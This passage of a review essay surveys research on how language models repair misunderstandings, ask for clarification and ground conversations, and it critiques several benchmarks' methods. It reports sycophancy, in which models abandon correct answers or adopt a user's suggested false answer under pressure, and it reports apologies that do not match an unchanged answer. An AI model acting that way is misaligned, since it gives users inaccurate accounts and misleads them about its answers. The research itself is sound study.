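The test also stops after one reply. Nobody supplies the missing word, so it measures whether a model initiates repair but not whether the repair succeeds. The models tested are several generations old.

### Questions with more than one answer

Ambiguity can be harder to notice than noise in a recording, because an ambiguous question sounds complete and a listener can answer it without realising that it has another meaning. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

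Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, put 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When asked the question itself, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked what the user meant most often, but for at most about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia improved their answers and made them ask for clarification even less often.

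Su and Cardie conclude that the models can detect ambiguous questions but don't show it. This somewhat overstates the models' ability, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying about 90 per cent of the clear questions but at most 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones. A model can also deal with ambiguity without asking anything, for example by naming all three actresses. That reply gives the user what they need, but Su and Cardie's method would count it as a direct answer.

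Current assistants ask questions more often, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), so the quality of those questions matters more. By the standard people follow, a good question locates the trouble precisely and is easy to answer. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tests whether models ask what they need to know before writing a program from an ambiguous description. Models often asked one of the right questions, but when a description needed two, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked both only 8 per cent of the time. A programmer who asked only one of the two would still build the wrong thing. *CLAIM* (2026) reviews several other benchmarks with similar results, in which models solve a fully specified problem but can't identify what is missing from an incomplete one.

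Asking more questions isn't enough by itself to repair a misunderstanding, and a count of questions doesn't show how much a model learned. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave three models plans involving a person and a robot that didn't match the person's goals. A Mistral model asked six questions on average, a Qwen model four and a Gemma model two. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goals, and fewer than a fifth of Qwen's were purely about the goals themselves.

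User ratings may not reveal the difference either. *Is That Clear?* raises the possibility that users who have answered clarifying questions feel better understood and so rely more on the advice that follows. If so, even pointless questions could raise satisfaction scores, much as people were satisfied with Garfinkel's counsellor, whose answers were random.

### Problems without a solution

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied repair in four-turn conversations about maths problems, of which 2,511 can be solved and 2,600 can't. In one unsolvable problem, a girl called Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows with "-6 crayons" in each. The user asks the question, the model responds, the user challenges the response, and the model responds again.

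The researchers counted a response to an unsolvable problem as correct if the model gave no number and made clear that it couldn't commit to an answer. They also trained a program to detect whether the wrong responses at least mentioned the problem.

| Model | Solvable problems, correct | Unsolvable problems, correct | Wrong responses to unsolvable problems that mention the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
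| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.95 | 0.18 | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 47% |

All five models were good at arithmetic, but each gave a number for more than half of the unsolvable problems. The last column makes this look less serious. GPT-4o remarked that the negative numbers in Faye's problem suggested an error, assumed that the user meant six crayons, and answered 96. The test scores this as wrong, but a conversation analyst would see it as close to "You mean six?", because the reply states an interpretation that the user can accept or correct. Claude multiplied and answered −96 without indicating any trouble.

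If such replies count as partial repair, GPT-4o did not mention the trouble in about 23 per cent of unsolvable problems, and DeepSeek did not in about 38 per cent. These estimates are rough because the detection program learned from only 100 hand-labelled responses, ignores word order, and was right 75 per cent of the time.

The user's challenge in the third turn took one of three forms. The first was just "Are you sure?" The second named the model's answer, as in "Are you sure that 460 is correct?" The third offered an incorrect alternative, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?" These correspond roughly to the open request, restricted request and restricted offer that people use in repair. Lachenmaier and colleagues call the challenges third-position repair, but they are closer to a listener asking "He is?", because the user is questioning the model's answer rather than correcting a misunderstanding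 of the original problem.

On the solvable problems, the models responded to these challenges very differently:

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | up to 62% |

When challenged, GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers but also repeated 72 to 82 per cent of their wrong ones. DeepSeek had about the same chance of ending with the right answer whether its first answer was right or wrong. An appendix gives DeepSeek's overall accuracy on solvable problems after the challenges as 0.37, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Even if it had kept only 57 per cent of its right answers and corrected none of its wrong ones, it would have scored 0.54.

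Mistral responded differently depending on how the user challenged it. When the user named the answer, it kept 92 per cent of its right answers and corrected the most mistakes. It kept only about 63 per cent of its right answers when the user just asked "Are you sure?" or suggested 36. This fits the finding that specific requests make repair easier in human conversation, though only one of the five models clearly showed the pattern.

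On this evidence, "Second-Guesser" is an unfair name for Claude on solvable problems, where it kept 98 per cent of its right answers. Its correction rate there is uncertain because it made only about 50 mistakes. The name fits better on the unsolvable problems. After a plain challenge, Claude withdrew between a third and just under half of its unjustified numbers. When the user suggested 36, it withdrew only 13 per cent of them and often adopted the suggestion. It answered "36" to 1,127 unsolvable problems, more than 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. GPT-4o showed no such tendency to switch to 36.

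The researchers used the same false answer for every problem. They took the median correct answer, 24, and chose the next number that was never correct, 36. That is a believable mistake when the correct answer is 30 but not when it is 460, so the results probably understate how persuasive a well-chosen false answer would be. The study also covers only maths, where it is easy to tell who is right, and only models that their developers have since replaced.

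### Why repair is not the opposite of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers commonly test it by challenging a correct answer and counting how often the model abandons it. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on such a test, but it would fail at repair because it would also keep its wrong answers when challenged. A test of repair therefore has to challenge both right and wrong answers and score them separately.

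Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, did this with four small open models and multiple-choice questions. After every answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee measured the cave rate *k*, which is the share of right answers that the model gave up, and the correction rate *c*, which is the share of wrong answers that it put right. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, the challenge changes its accuracy by:

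```
Δ = (1 − a)·c − a·k

Qwen3-4B, short reply:  0.342 × 0.123 − 0.658 × 0.084 = −0.013
Qwen3-4B, full reply:   0.340 × 0.432 − 0.660 × 0.136 = +0.057
```

The two lines differ only in how much the model could write before giving its final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens, or a few sentences, it rarely had room to find its mistake. With 1,024, it corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers and gained almost six percentage points overall. Caving also rose, but by much less, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. A sycophancy test that allows only short replies would have missed nearly all of this benefit.

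The challenge helps only when a model's initial accuracy, *a*, is below c/(c + k), where c is its correction rate and k is its cave rate. For Qwen3-4B with full replies, this threshold is 76 per cent. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose by reconsidering. In the maths experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cave rate of about 2 per cent and a correction rate between 12 and 24 per cent, so it would break even at an accuracy of roughly 86 to 92 per cent. It started at 98 per cent, and the challenges lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

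*Not One Belief* (2026), however, found that on short factual questions, challenges that gave no reason led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. Models adopted a suggested answer mostly because it appeared in the message, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. The type of question may explain why Lee's result was different. A model can rework a calculation or reconsider four answer options, but it can't produce a date it doesn't know by thinking longer.

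Attempts to reduce sycophancy can make models stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared two of Anthropic's newer models. When the user suggested a different answer, Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 78 per cent, so Opus 5 would score much better on a sycophancy test. But when a more credible source, such as a textbook, gave good reason to revise the answer, Opus 5 revised it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models trained or adjusted to resist pressure, and traced it to overlapping parts of the network.

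Some models avoid this trade-off, at least where they can check the facts themselves. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models computer-generated student solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. All the models caught at least 90 per cent of the planted mistakes. They differed far more when the student insisted that a correct solution was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6 and 50 per cent of these correct solutions. The leading models did almost perfectly on both tasks.

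The comparison is not quite even. The student with faulty work only asks whether it is correct, while the student with correct work reports that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagree, and asks where the mistake is. Those reports are evidence as well as pressure, and a human tutor might also recheck the work. The researchers did not try a neutral question with correct work, so they can't separate the effect of the student's insistence from a general tendency to find fault.

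Real users' objections are also weaker evidence of a mistake than simulated users' objections. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that people objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them. When it did, they pushed back 19 per cent of the time if its position was correct and 24 per cent if it was incorrect. A language model playing the user pushed back 21 and 49 per cent of the time. A smaller check with different judgments of correctness found a larger difference among real users, 14 against 27 per cent. Even so, an experimenter who relies on simulated users may teach a model to trust real users' objections too much.

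### Apologies that change nothing

Whether the model changes its answer is only one part of a repair. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used CA to distinguish six kinds of challenge: a user may dispute the claim, its evidence, its agreement with established knowledge, the model's competence or the model's right to advise, or may object that the advice could do harm. They collected 32,340 responses from 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and classified what each model did with its claim separately from how it treated the user.

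Models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of responses and apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85 per cent. They openly resisted in only 2.3 per cent. A third of the responses contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those kept the original claim, compared with 68 per cent of responses without an apology. An apology therefore hardly helps a user tell whether the model has changed its answer.

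Keeping the claim was often right, since about 96 per cent of the initial answers to factual questions were correct. The problem is that the apology does not match the answer that follows it. A user who reads "You're absolutely right, I apologise" may stop there and miss that the answer is the same as before. By contrast, the press officer who corrected the engineer about shelters and roads could tell from the engineer's "Oh!" and list of roads that the correction had worked.

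The type of challenge also mattered, and its effect varied between models, so a test that used only "Are you sure?" would miss these differences. Models became more likely to stand by a piece of advice when the user questioned the evidence for it, and less likely when the user said the model wasn't qualified to give it. When the user said a claim was factually wrong, Sonnet 4.6 kept the claim more often than usual, while a small DeepSeek model gave way much more often.

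### A forum where nobody comes back

In all these experiments, somebody challenges the model directly and waits for a reply. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without an experimenter on Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents post and comment. They compared five Moltbook communities during three weeks in January and February 2026 with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from before 2022 to exclude text by language models.

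The researchers searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find challenges, then checked whether the challenged author returned to the discussion. On Reddit 40.9 per cent did, compared with 1.2 per cent on Moltbook. The researchers also counted cases in which the author returned, the exchange continued, and the author's own contribution was a genuine repair. They found this in 34.4 per cent of a Reddit sample and in 4 of 1,005 cases on Moltbook.

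The search worked badly on the agents' writing. An AI judge confirmed 66 per cent of the supposed challenges on Reddit but only 22 per cent on Moltbook, so most of the agents that failed to respond hadn't been challenged. Even if every return on Moltbook followed a genuine challenge, the rate there would rise only to about 5 per cent, still far below Reddit's.

The gap exists mainly because Moltbook agents hardly ever return to a discussion, whether or not they are challenged. Only 6 per cent of comments on Moltbook reply to another comment, compared with 66 per cent on Reddit. Even on Reddit, authors returned after a challenge only 6 percentage points more often than after other replies at a similar point in the thread.

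Zhang and colleagues gave four models a challenge under different conditions to find out whether the agents lacked the ability or the opportunity to make repairs. GPT-5.4 used phrases typical of repair in 40.9 per cent of cases when it could read the challenge, and in 7.8 per cent when it couldn't. Showing it a comment of the same length on the same topic, but without a challenge, made no difference. A model can't answer an objection it hasn't seen, so a forum would probably get more repair from the same models if it showed agents the replies to their posts.

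### Who decides what counts as repair

That last experiment counted phrases such as "sorry", "to clarify" and "you're right". Some of the same researchers tested nearly the same list on a much larger set of agent conversations in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They compared the list with an AI judge and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For repair, kappa was between 0.01 and 0.03. Earlier, on a sample chosen to contain many repairs, human annotators had confirmed 91 per cent of the repairs the list found, but it had missed about half of those they identified. Such a list can count empty apologies, like those Alnasser and colleagues described, as repairs and miss corrections that use none of its phrases.

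An AI judge is better suited to the task because it can read the whole exchange, but different judges apply different thresholds. In the forum study, GPT-5.4 found substantive repair in 47.4 per cent of 500 Reddit cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 22.2 per cent of the same cases. Both put Moltbook under 3 per cent, so the comparison between the forums holds with either judge. But the two Reddit figures are too far apart for either to be a reliable estimate of how often people there repair.

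A model used as a judge may also favour its own responses. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the responses in the masked recordings, and it was one of the seven models tested. It only had to label each response as repair, refusal or something else, which leaves less room for bias than a mark out of ten. But they report no comparison with human judgments, and labelling a response as a refusal rather than a request for clarification changes its score by half a point.

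People don't agree on these distinctions much better. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, two experts judged whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, and agreed with a kappa of 0.54. The AI judge's agreement with one of them was 0.52. Both figures rose to 0.67 when the only question was whether the claim had broadly survived. Zhang and colleagues had to discard all of one annotator's labels because that person had judged whether each challenge was substantive rather than whether anyone had repaired anything.

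## Grounding, or how speakers establish that they have understood each other

Speakers use repair to fix problems of understanding, but they also need to establish that they have understood something well enough for present purposes. Psychologists call this process grounding. Researchers who measure understanding between people and language models usually start from the psychological theory of grounding rather than from CA, probably because its categories are acts that a program can count.

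### How a remark becomes shared

In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer set out the theory that a speaker and a listener make each contribution to a conversation together, in two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. For example, a receptionist can let an unfamiliar surname pass in small talk, but she needs the spelling when she has to find a patient's record.

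Clark and Schaefer describe five kinds of evidence, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest. Suppose again that a patient says "I need to move my appointment to Friday."

| Evidence | What the receptionist might do |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keep looking at the patient |
| A relevant next turn | "Morning or afternoon?" |
| Acknowledgement | "OK." |
| Demonstration | "So you won't be coming in on Thursday." |
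| Display | "To Friday." |

"To Friday" is itself a presentation, so the patient has to accept it, perhaps with "yes", and the receptionist then has to accept the "yes". Clark and Schaefer avoid an endless series of acceptances by proposing that each one needs weaker evidence than the last, so the receptionist can accept the "yes" just by continuing the conversation.

What the two of them establish joins their common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that they share and take each other to share.

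In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Clark and Susan Brennan added an account of the effort that grounding takes. People try to minimize the total work they both do to get something understood, which psychologists call the principle of least collaborative effort. The amount of work depends on the medium, including whether people are in the same place, can see and hear each other, receive messages immediately, can both send at the same time, and can rely on turns arriving in order. It also depends on whether they can reread messages or revise them before sending. Face to face, a nod takes almost no effort and doesn't interrupt anyone. In typed conversation, an "OK" takes a whole message, so people acknowledge less and put more into each turn, but they can check what the other person wrote.

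A text chatbot again changes how much effort grounding takes. It can produce 500 words with no effort, but the user has to read them. A long answer that covers three possible meanings may save the user from typing a clarification, or it may take more of the user's time than a short question would have. The principle of least collaborative effort therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot should always ask for clarification.

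### Beliefs and displays

In Clark's theory, a contribution succeeds when both parties hold certain beliefs about each other, and what they say is evidence of those beliefs. Conversation analysts, using the next-turn proof procedure, rely only on the understanding that people display in their turns. They can show that the receptionist treated the patient's words as a request to rebook, but they don't claim that the two now hold a mutual belief.

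Clark and Schaefer rank a relevant next turn as weaker evidence of understanding than an acknowledgement. Conversation analysts usually treat the next turn as better evidence, because a speaker who says "OK" only claims to understand, while a receptionist who asks "Morning or afternoon?" shows what they understood.

The difference matters more when one party is a language model, which may not have beliefs at all. Most researchers who apply Clark's theory to models study observable acts, as conversation analysts do, so in practice their work is somewhat closer to CA. But they generally sort the acts into types and count them, whereas a conversation analyst would first ask what each act does at that point in the conversation.

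### Counting clarifications and acknowledgements

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took written conversations in which one person was the expert: an emotional supporter, an English teacher, or someone asking for charitable donations. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each expert turn, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 labelled both versions, and the researchers counted clarifications (checking the meaning of something already said), follow-ups (asking for more about it) and acknowledgements (such as "I see").

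These are the results for two of the three settings. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, on which chance scores 0.

| Setting | Act | People's turns | GPT-3.5's turns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| | Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| | Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Teaching | Follow-up | 12.0% | 11.6% | 0.17 |
| | Acknowledgement | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.18 |
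| | Clarification | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.00 |

On average, the model used 77.5 per cent fewer of these acts than people did. In teaching, it asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers but rarely in the same places. An invented example shows how this produces a low kappa. Suppose a teacher and a model each ask a follow-up question in 10 of 100 turns, and only two of those turns coincide. They agree on 84 turns, the two where both ask and the 82 where neither does. Two people who each asked in a random tenth of turns would agree on 82 by chance:

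```
kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11
```

Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, because there are often several good places to ask a question and two competent supporters will choose differently. When people did the same task on the emotional-support conversations, their kappa averaged a little under 0.4. The model scored well below that average.

Acknowledgements were scarce partly because Shaikh and colleagues counted only turns that did nothing except acknowledge. When GPT-3.5 wrote "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and went on to give advice, the turn didn't count. Chatbots seldom send a message that says only "I see", and users would probably be annoyed if they did.

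To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in the usual two stages and tested it along the way. Agreement with people showed no trend during the first stage, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. It fell steadily during the second, in which the model learns which of two replies a judge preferred. The training data may explain the fall, since questions appeared in 18.4 per cent of the rejected replies but only 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones. Someone comparing two replies out of context will tend to favour the one that already contains an answer.

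Preference training had a mixed effect on how often Mistral used these acts. Follow-ups fell from 20 to 16 per cent of its turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 per cent, more than people used. The clearer finding is that Mistral's placement of these acts became less like people's.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-ups to 42 per cent of turns, one and a half times the human rate. Its agreement with people on when to ask a follow-up more than doubled, to 0.26, though Shaikh and colleagues regard the improvement in agreement as minimal. Agreement on when to ask for clarification remained at chance or slightly below. An instruction can therefore make a model ask more often without making it better at detecting what is unclear.

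### What the logs show

Real users can react to what the model says, so they behave differently from the speakers in a prepared transcript. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns.

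They report that the models were three times less likely than people to clarify and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up. Both figures compare the models with their users, whose role in the conversation is different. Users clarified in 6 per cent of their turns and models in 2 per cent, but the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent. The clarification rate alone therefore doesn't show that models ask too little. The follow-up rate is better evidence, because users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the human assistants, and a difference in roles can't account for a sixteenfold gap.

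About 18 per cent of users' turns in the two chatbot logs repaired a misunderstanding, compared with 3 per cent in MultiWOZ. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since MultiWOZ users mostly wanted a booking or a simple fact. Still, the figures are consistent with models giving long answers based on guesses that users then correct.

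Trouble early in a conversation also predicted more trouble. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first message repaired or rephrased something, perhaps from an earlier session, was 12 per cent. If it did, the chance that the next one did too was 30 per cent. In Bing Chat the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. However, the first message is an unusually low baseline, because there is little to correct yet. Across whole conversations, roughly 23 per cent of users' turns were repairs or rephrasings, which is much closer to 30 per cent. The figures also do not show that one failure causes the next, since a vague request or a task beyond the model's ability would also produce a run of corrections.

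Shaikh and colleagues turned these logs into a benchmark, Rifts, with 1,740 opening messages. They trained a small model to predict from the opening message whether the user would later have to clarify, correct or follow up. If it predicted any of these, the model being tested was supposed to ask a question. Otherwise, the tested model was supposed to just answer. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They were almost always right when no question was needed, but asked the expected question in only 2 per cent of the other cases.

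That result is striking, but the models are now old and the scoring is harsh. One message that the test treats as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?" A doctor might ask about a recent fall, but a list of common causes is also a sensible reply. The researchers more than doubled a small Llama model's score by prompting it to ask questions whenever a forecaster predicted trouble. A similar forecaster had selected the test messages, so some of this gain may come from agreement between the two forecasters.

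### When instructions arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured whether a failure to ask matters, which counting questions doesn't show. They took 600 instructions from existing tests in six areas, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into small pieces. One instruction is about a boy called Jay who is making snowballs. The user first asks how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

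A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The tested model could ask questions, guess or wait. By the end, it had received everything it needed unless it had already given the right answer. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models scored on average 39 per cent lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. They kept about 95 per cent of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so rewording did not cause the drop.

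GPT-4o's averages on four of the tasks help to locate the problem:

| How the user gave the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 93.0 |
| List of pieces, all at once | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then everything again at the end | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contained all the information the model had needed to score 90.9. It still scored 14 points lower, so something earlier in the conversation lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose complete solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own mistaken attempts. In Clark's terms, they treated a presentation as complete when the user had only just begun it.

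Models' scores didn't fall when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, so the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the problem. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact, whereas a new fact about melting changes the whole answer to the snowball problem.

The researchers attribute most of the drop to unreliability. They ran every conversation ten times and defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability more than doubled. But on the four tasks they marked simply as right or wrong, a model that solves a problem in two runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one that always solves it. A severe loss of ability could therefore show up entirely as unreliability.

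Newer models have narrowed the gap. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found a drop of 33 per cent for models from GPT-5 onwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the test with five models and found losses ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. These are absolute losses, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages.

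Li and colleagues also tested how much harm the models' own earlier replies did. They took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. This was a poor general remedy, raising scores by only 2.7 points on average. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks in which the model had to issue commands to other software but fell by 13 points on programming, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are often useful.

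### Whether the user or the model is to blame

The simulated user in these experiments never corrects the model's wrong assumptions and just supplies the next piece of information. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a major cause of the drop, because a model may take the user's silence about its guess as approval. That inference would be reasonable by Clark and Schaefer's standards, since they count a listener who continues with a relevant next turn as having accepted what came before.

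Real users do correct chatbots in the WildChat and Bing logs, so the simulation may exaggerate the damage. Laban and colleagues think it probably understates the damage, since real users also give up, change their minds or never supply what the model needs. Nobody has settled which effect is larger. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions from real patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. The drop is consistent with the problem also occurring outside the simulation, although patients' later questions may be harder.

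Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can solve the problem, because information about what the user wants is missing from the conversation. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment, in which the user eventually supplies all the information. When they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear request, using general rules learned from earlier failures, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5 to 72.6 per cent. The second model could do this only because most of the necessary information was already in the conversation.

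Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models, given a task in pieces, to match the same models given the whole task at once. Afterwards, the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. This shows that the failure Laban and colleagues measured isn't built into language models, though it doesn't prove that the trained models would cope with a real user's changes of mind.

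### Requests that build on earlier ones

Users often ask follow-up questions that depend on an earlier answer. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests how models handle such questions, using a benchmark of 2,620 problems in which a model can call on other software for information. One problem begins with a simulated user who has heard that there is "a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The simulated user reveals that this means a Lakers basketball game in October only if the model asks. Two further requests then build on the conversation.

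The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6 per cent of individual requests but all three requests in only 39.8 per cent of dialogues. Much of this difference is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 69.6 per cent chance on each request would complete all three about 34 per cent of the time. Opus did better than that, so its successes clustered in the same dialogues. The lower figure matters to a user who needs all three answers, but it isn't evidence that conversations get worse as they go on.

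Success by position in the dialogue is more relevant. All nine models did best on the opening request. Opus resolved 74.7 per cent of those, 65.4 per cent of the first follow-ups and 68.6 per cent of the second. Gholami and colleagues warn against attributing the decline to reliance on earlier talk, because the language model that judged success was given only the software's output for the current request. Without that part of the common ground, it might have marked a fact as invented when the assistant had looked it up earlier and reused it correctly.

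The benchmark also casts doubt on using general ratings of dialogue quality to judge whether a model has found out what the user wanted. GPT-5.4-mini got the highest overall rating for qualities such as consistency, relevance and efficiency, but resolved the second-smallest share of requests. Across the nine models, the ranking by overall rating and the ranking by share of requests resolved correlated at only 0.23.

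### Learning by overhearing

Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* that language models are poor at deciding when to ask for clarification partly because they learn as overhearers. Clark distinguished participants in a conversation from overhearers, who can listen but have no right to intervene. Overhearers who don't follow have to guess, whereas participants can ask. Experiments have found that overhearers understand less than participants, even when they hear every word.

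A model that learns to imitate transcripts is in the overhearer's position. Suppose one person says that magpies are building a nest outside and the other asks "Building what?" The question depended on what that listener had heard and was thinking about, and another listener might have said "I saw that." A transcript contains only the response one person chose at each point, not what led to it or the other responses that would have been just as good. Madureira and Schlangen conclude that such data can't fully teach a model when to ask for clarification.

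They tested part of this in a pilot study. In the game CoDraw, one player describes a picture and another rebuilds it from clip art. Three annotators looked at 90 moments from recorded games and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The original player had asked at half of them. One annotator would have asked in 36 per cent of cases and another in 85 per cent. The average kappa among the three was 0.18. It dropped to 0.06 when the original player was included, which implies that the annotators agreed with the player no better than chance.

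The annotators' F1 score, which counts missed requests and extra ones equally, was 0.51. The researchers compare this with 0.41 for the best trained models and find the annotators only slightly better. The comparison is less favourable to the annotators than that, because tossing a coin would score 0.5 on a sample in which half the moments contain a request. In the full game data, only about 11 per cent of the player's turns contain one, and a coin would score about 0.18. If the models were tested on that natural mix, they did considerably better than chance, while the annotators did about as well as chance.

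The pilot supports the claim that a transcript doesn't reveal when a particular person will ask for clarification. A model may still be able to learn to ask well, because it needs to ask when the answer would improve its next action rather than reproduce one player's choices. Madureira and Schlangen accept that useful systems don't have to behave like people, and they suggest that models learn by taking part in conversations and experiencing the consequences. Chen and colleagues' method is a step in that direction, since the model learns from how its own multi-turn behaviour compares with what it can do when fully informed, rather than from someone else's clarification requests.

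Preference training goes beyond imitation, but it can still have this problem because the judges who compare two replies are usually overhearers themselves. A wrong guess doesn't affect them, so they may prefer a confident answer to the question that would have prevented the mistake.

The argument also applies to conversation analysts and anyone else who studies recordings, because they can't recover what the speakers privately knew. But the next-turn proof procedure doesn't require that knowledge. A request for clarification shows that the listener treated something as a problem, whatever caused it. The procedure can therefore help explain a question that somebody asked, but it is much less help in deciding whether somebody who stayed silent should have asked one.

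### What users come to expect

Users also have to work out what they share with a chatbot. *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot* (Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin, 2025) covers 96 English conversations that 32 Hungarian university students had with Meta's BlenderBot over three consecutive days. The paper distinguishes core common ground, which people assume from the start, from emergent common ground, which they build as they talk.

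The students' average conversation with the chatbot grew from 30 turns on the first day to 37 on the second and 39 on the third. Twenty students opened with a plain greeting on the first day and twelve on the third. On each of the later days, eight or nine opened by referring to a previous meeting, as in "Hi again, how's nursing school?", which treated the earlier conversation as something they shared with the chatbot.

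BlenderBot often violated such assumptions. It told one student that it disliked snakes, soon afterwards said that it loved them, and then contradicted itself again. When another student asked whether the cat had got its tongue, it replied that it was angry with its cat. The student took the first literal answer for a joke, but left when the chatbot kept talking about the cat. Some students adapted. One tried sarcasm, which the chatbot missed, and eventually asked outright, "Can we switch subjects?" The conversations went better when users said directly what they meant, because the chatbot could use facts and polite formulas but seldom recognised a hint.

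The students' endings are harder to interpret. On the first day, 25 of the 32 ended without any goodbye, and on the third day 21 did. Dombi and colleagues connect abrupt endings with the chatbot's failures and longer farewells with smoother conversations, and their examples support this. But the students had to type a command to finish, so they didn't need to say goodbye as they would with a person. The researchers had also asked them to get to know the chatbot, which invites talk about previous meetings.

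The researchers didn't interview the students, so they inferred beliefs about the chatbot from what the students wrote. A conversation analyst could accept most of the observations without that inference. A student who asks "How's nursing school?" treats the chatbot as somebody who remembers, whether or not the student believes it will. BlenderBot is also far less consistent than current chatbots, so today's users may have less reason to stop relying on hints, and may assume shared knowledge for longer before they discover it isn't there.

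## Action and accountability in conversations with chatbots

A student who greets a chatbot with "How's nursing school?" expects it to remember what she is referring to and to recognise her message as a friendly enquiry. If the reply is odd, she expects there to be a reason for it. Garfinkel used the term "accountability" for both the expectation of being recognised and the expectation of a reason.

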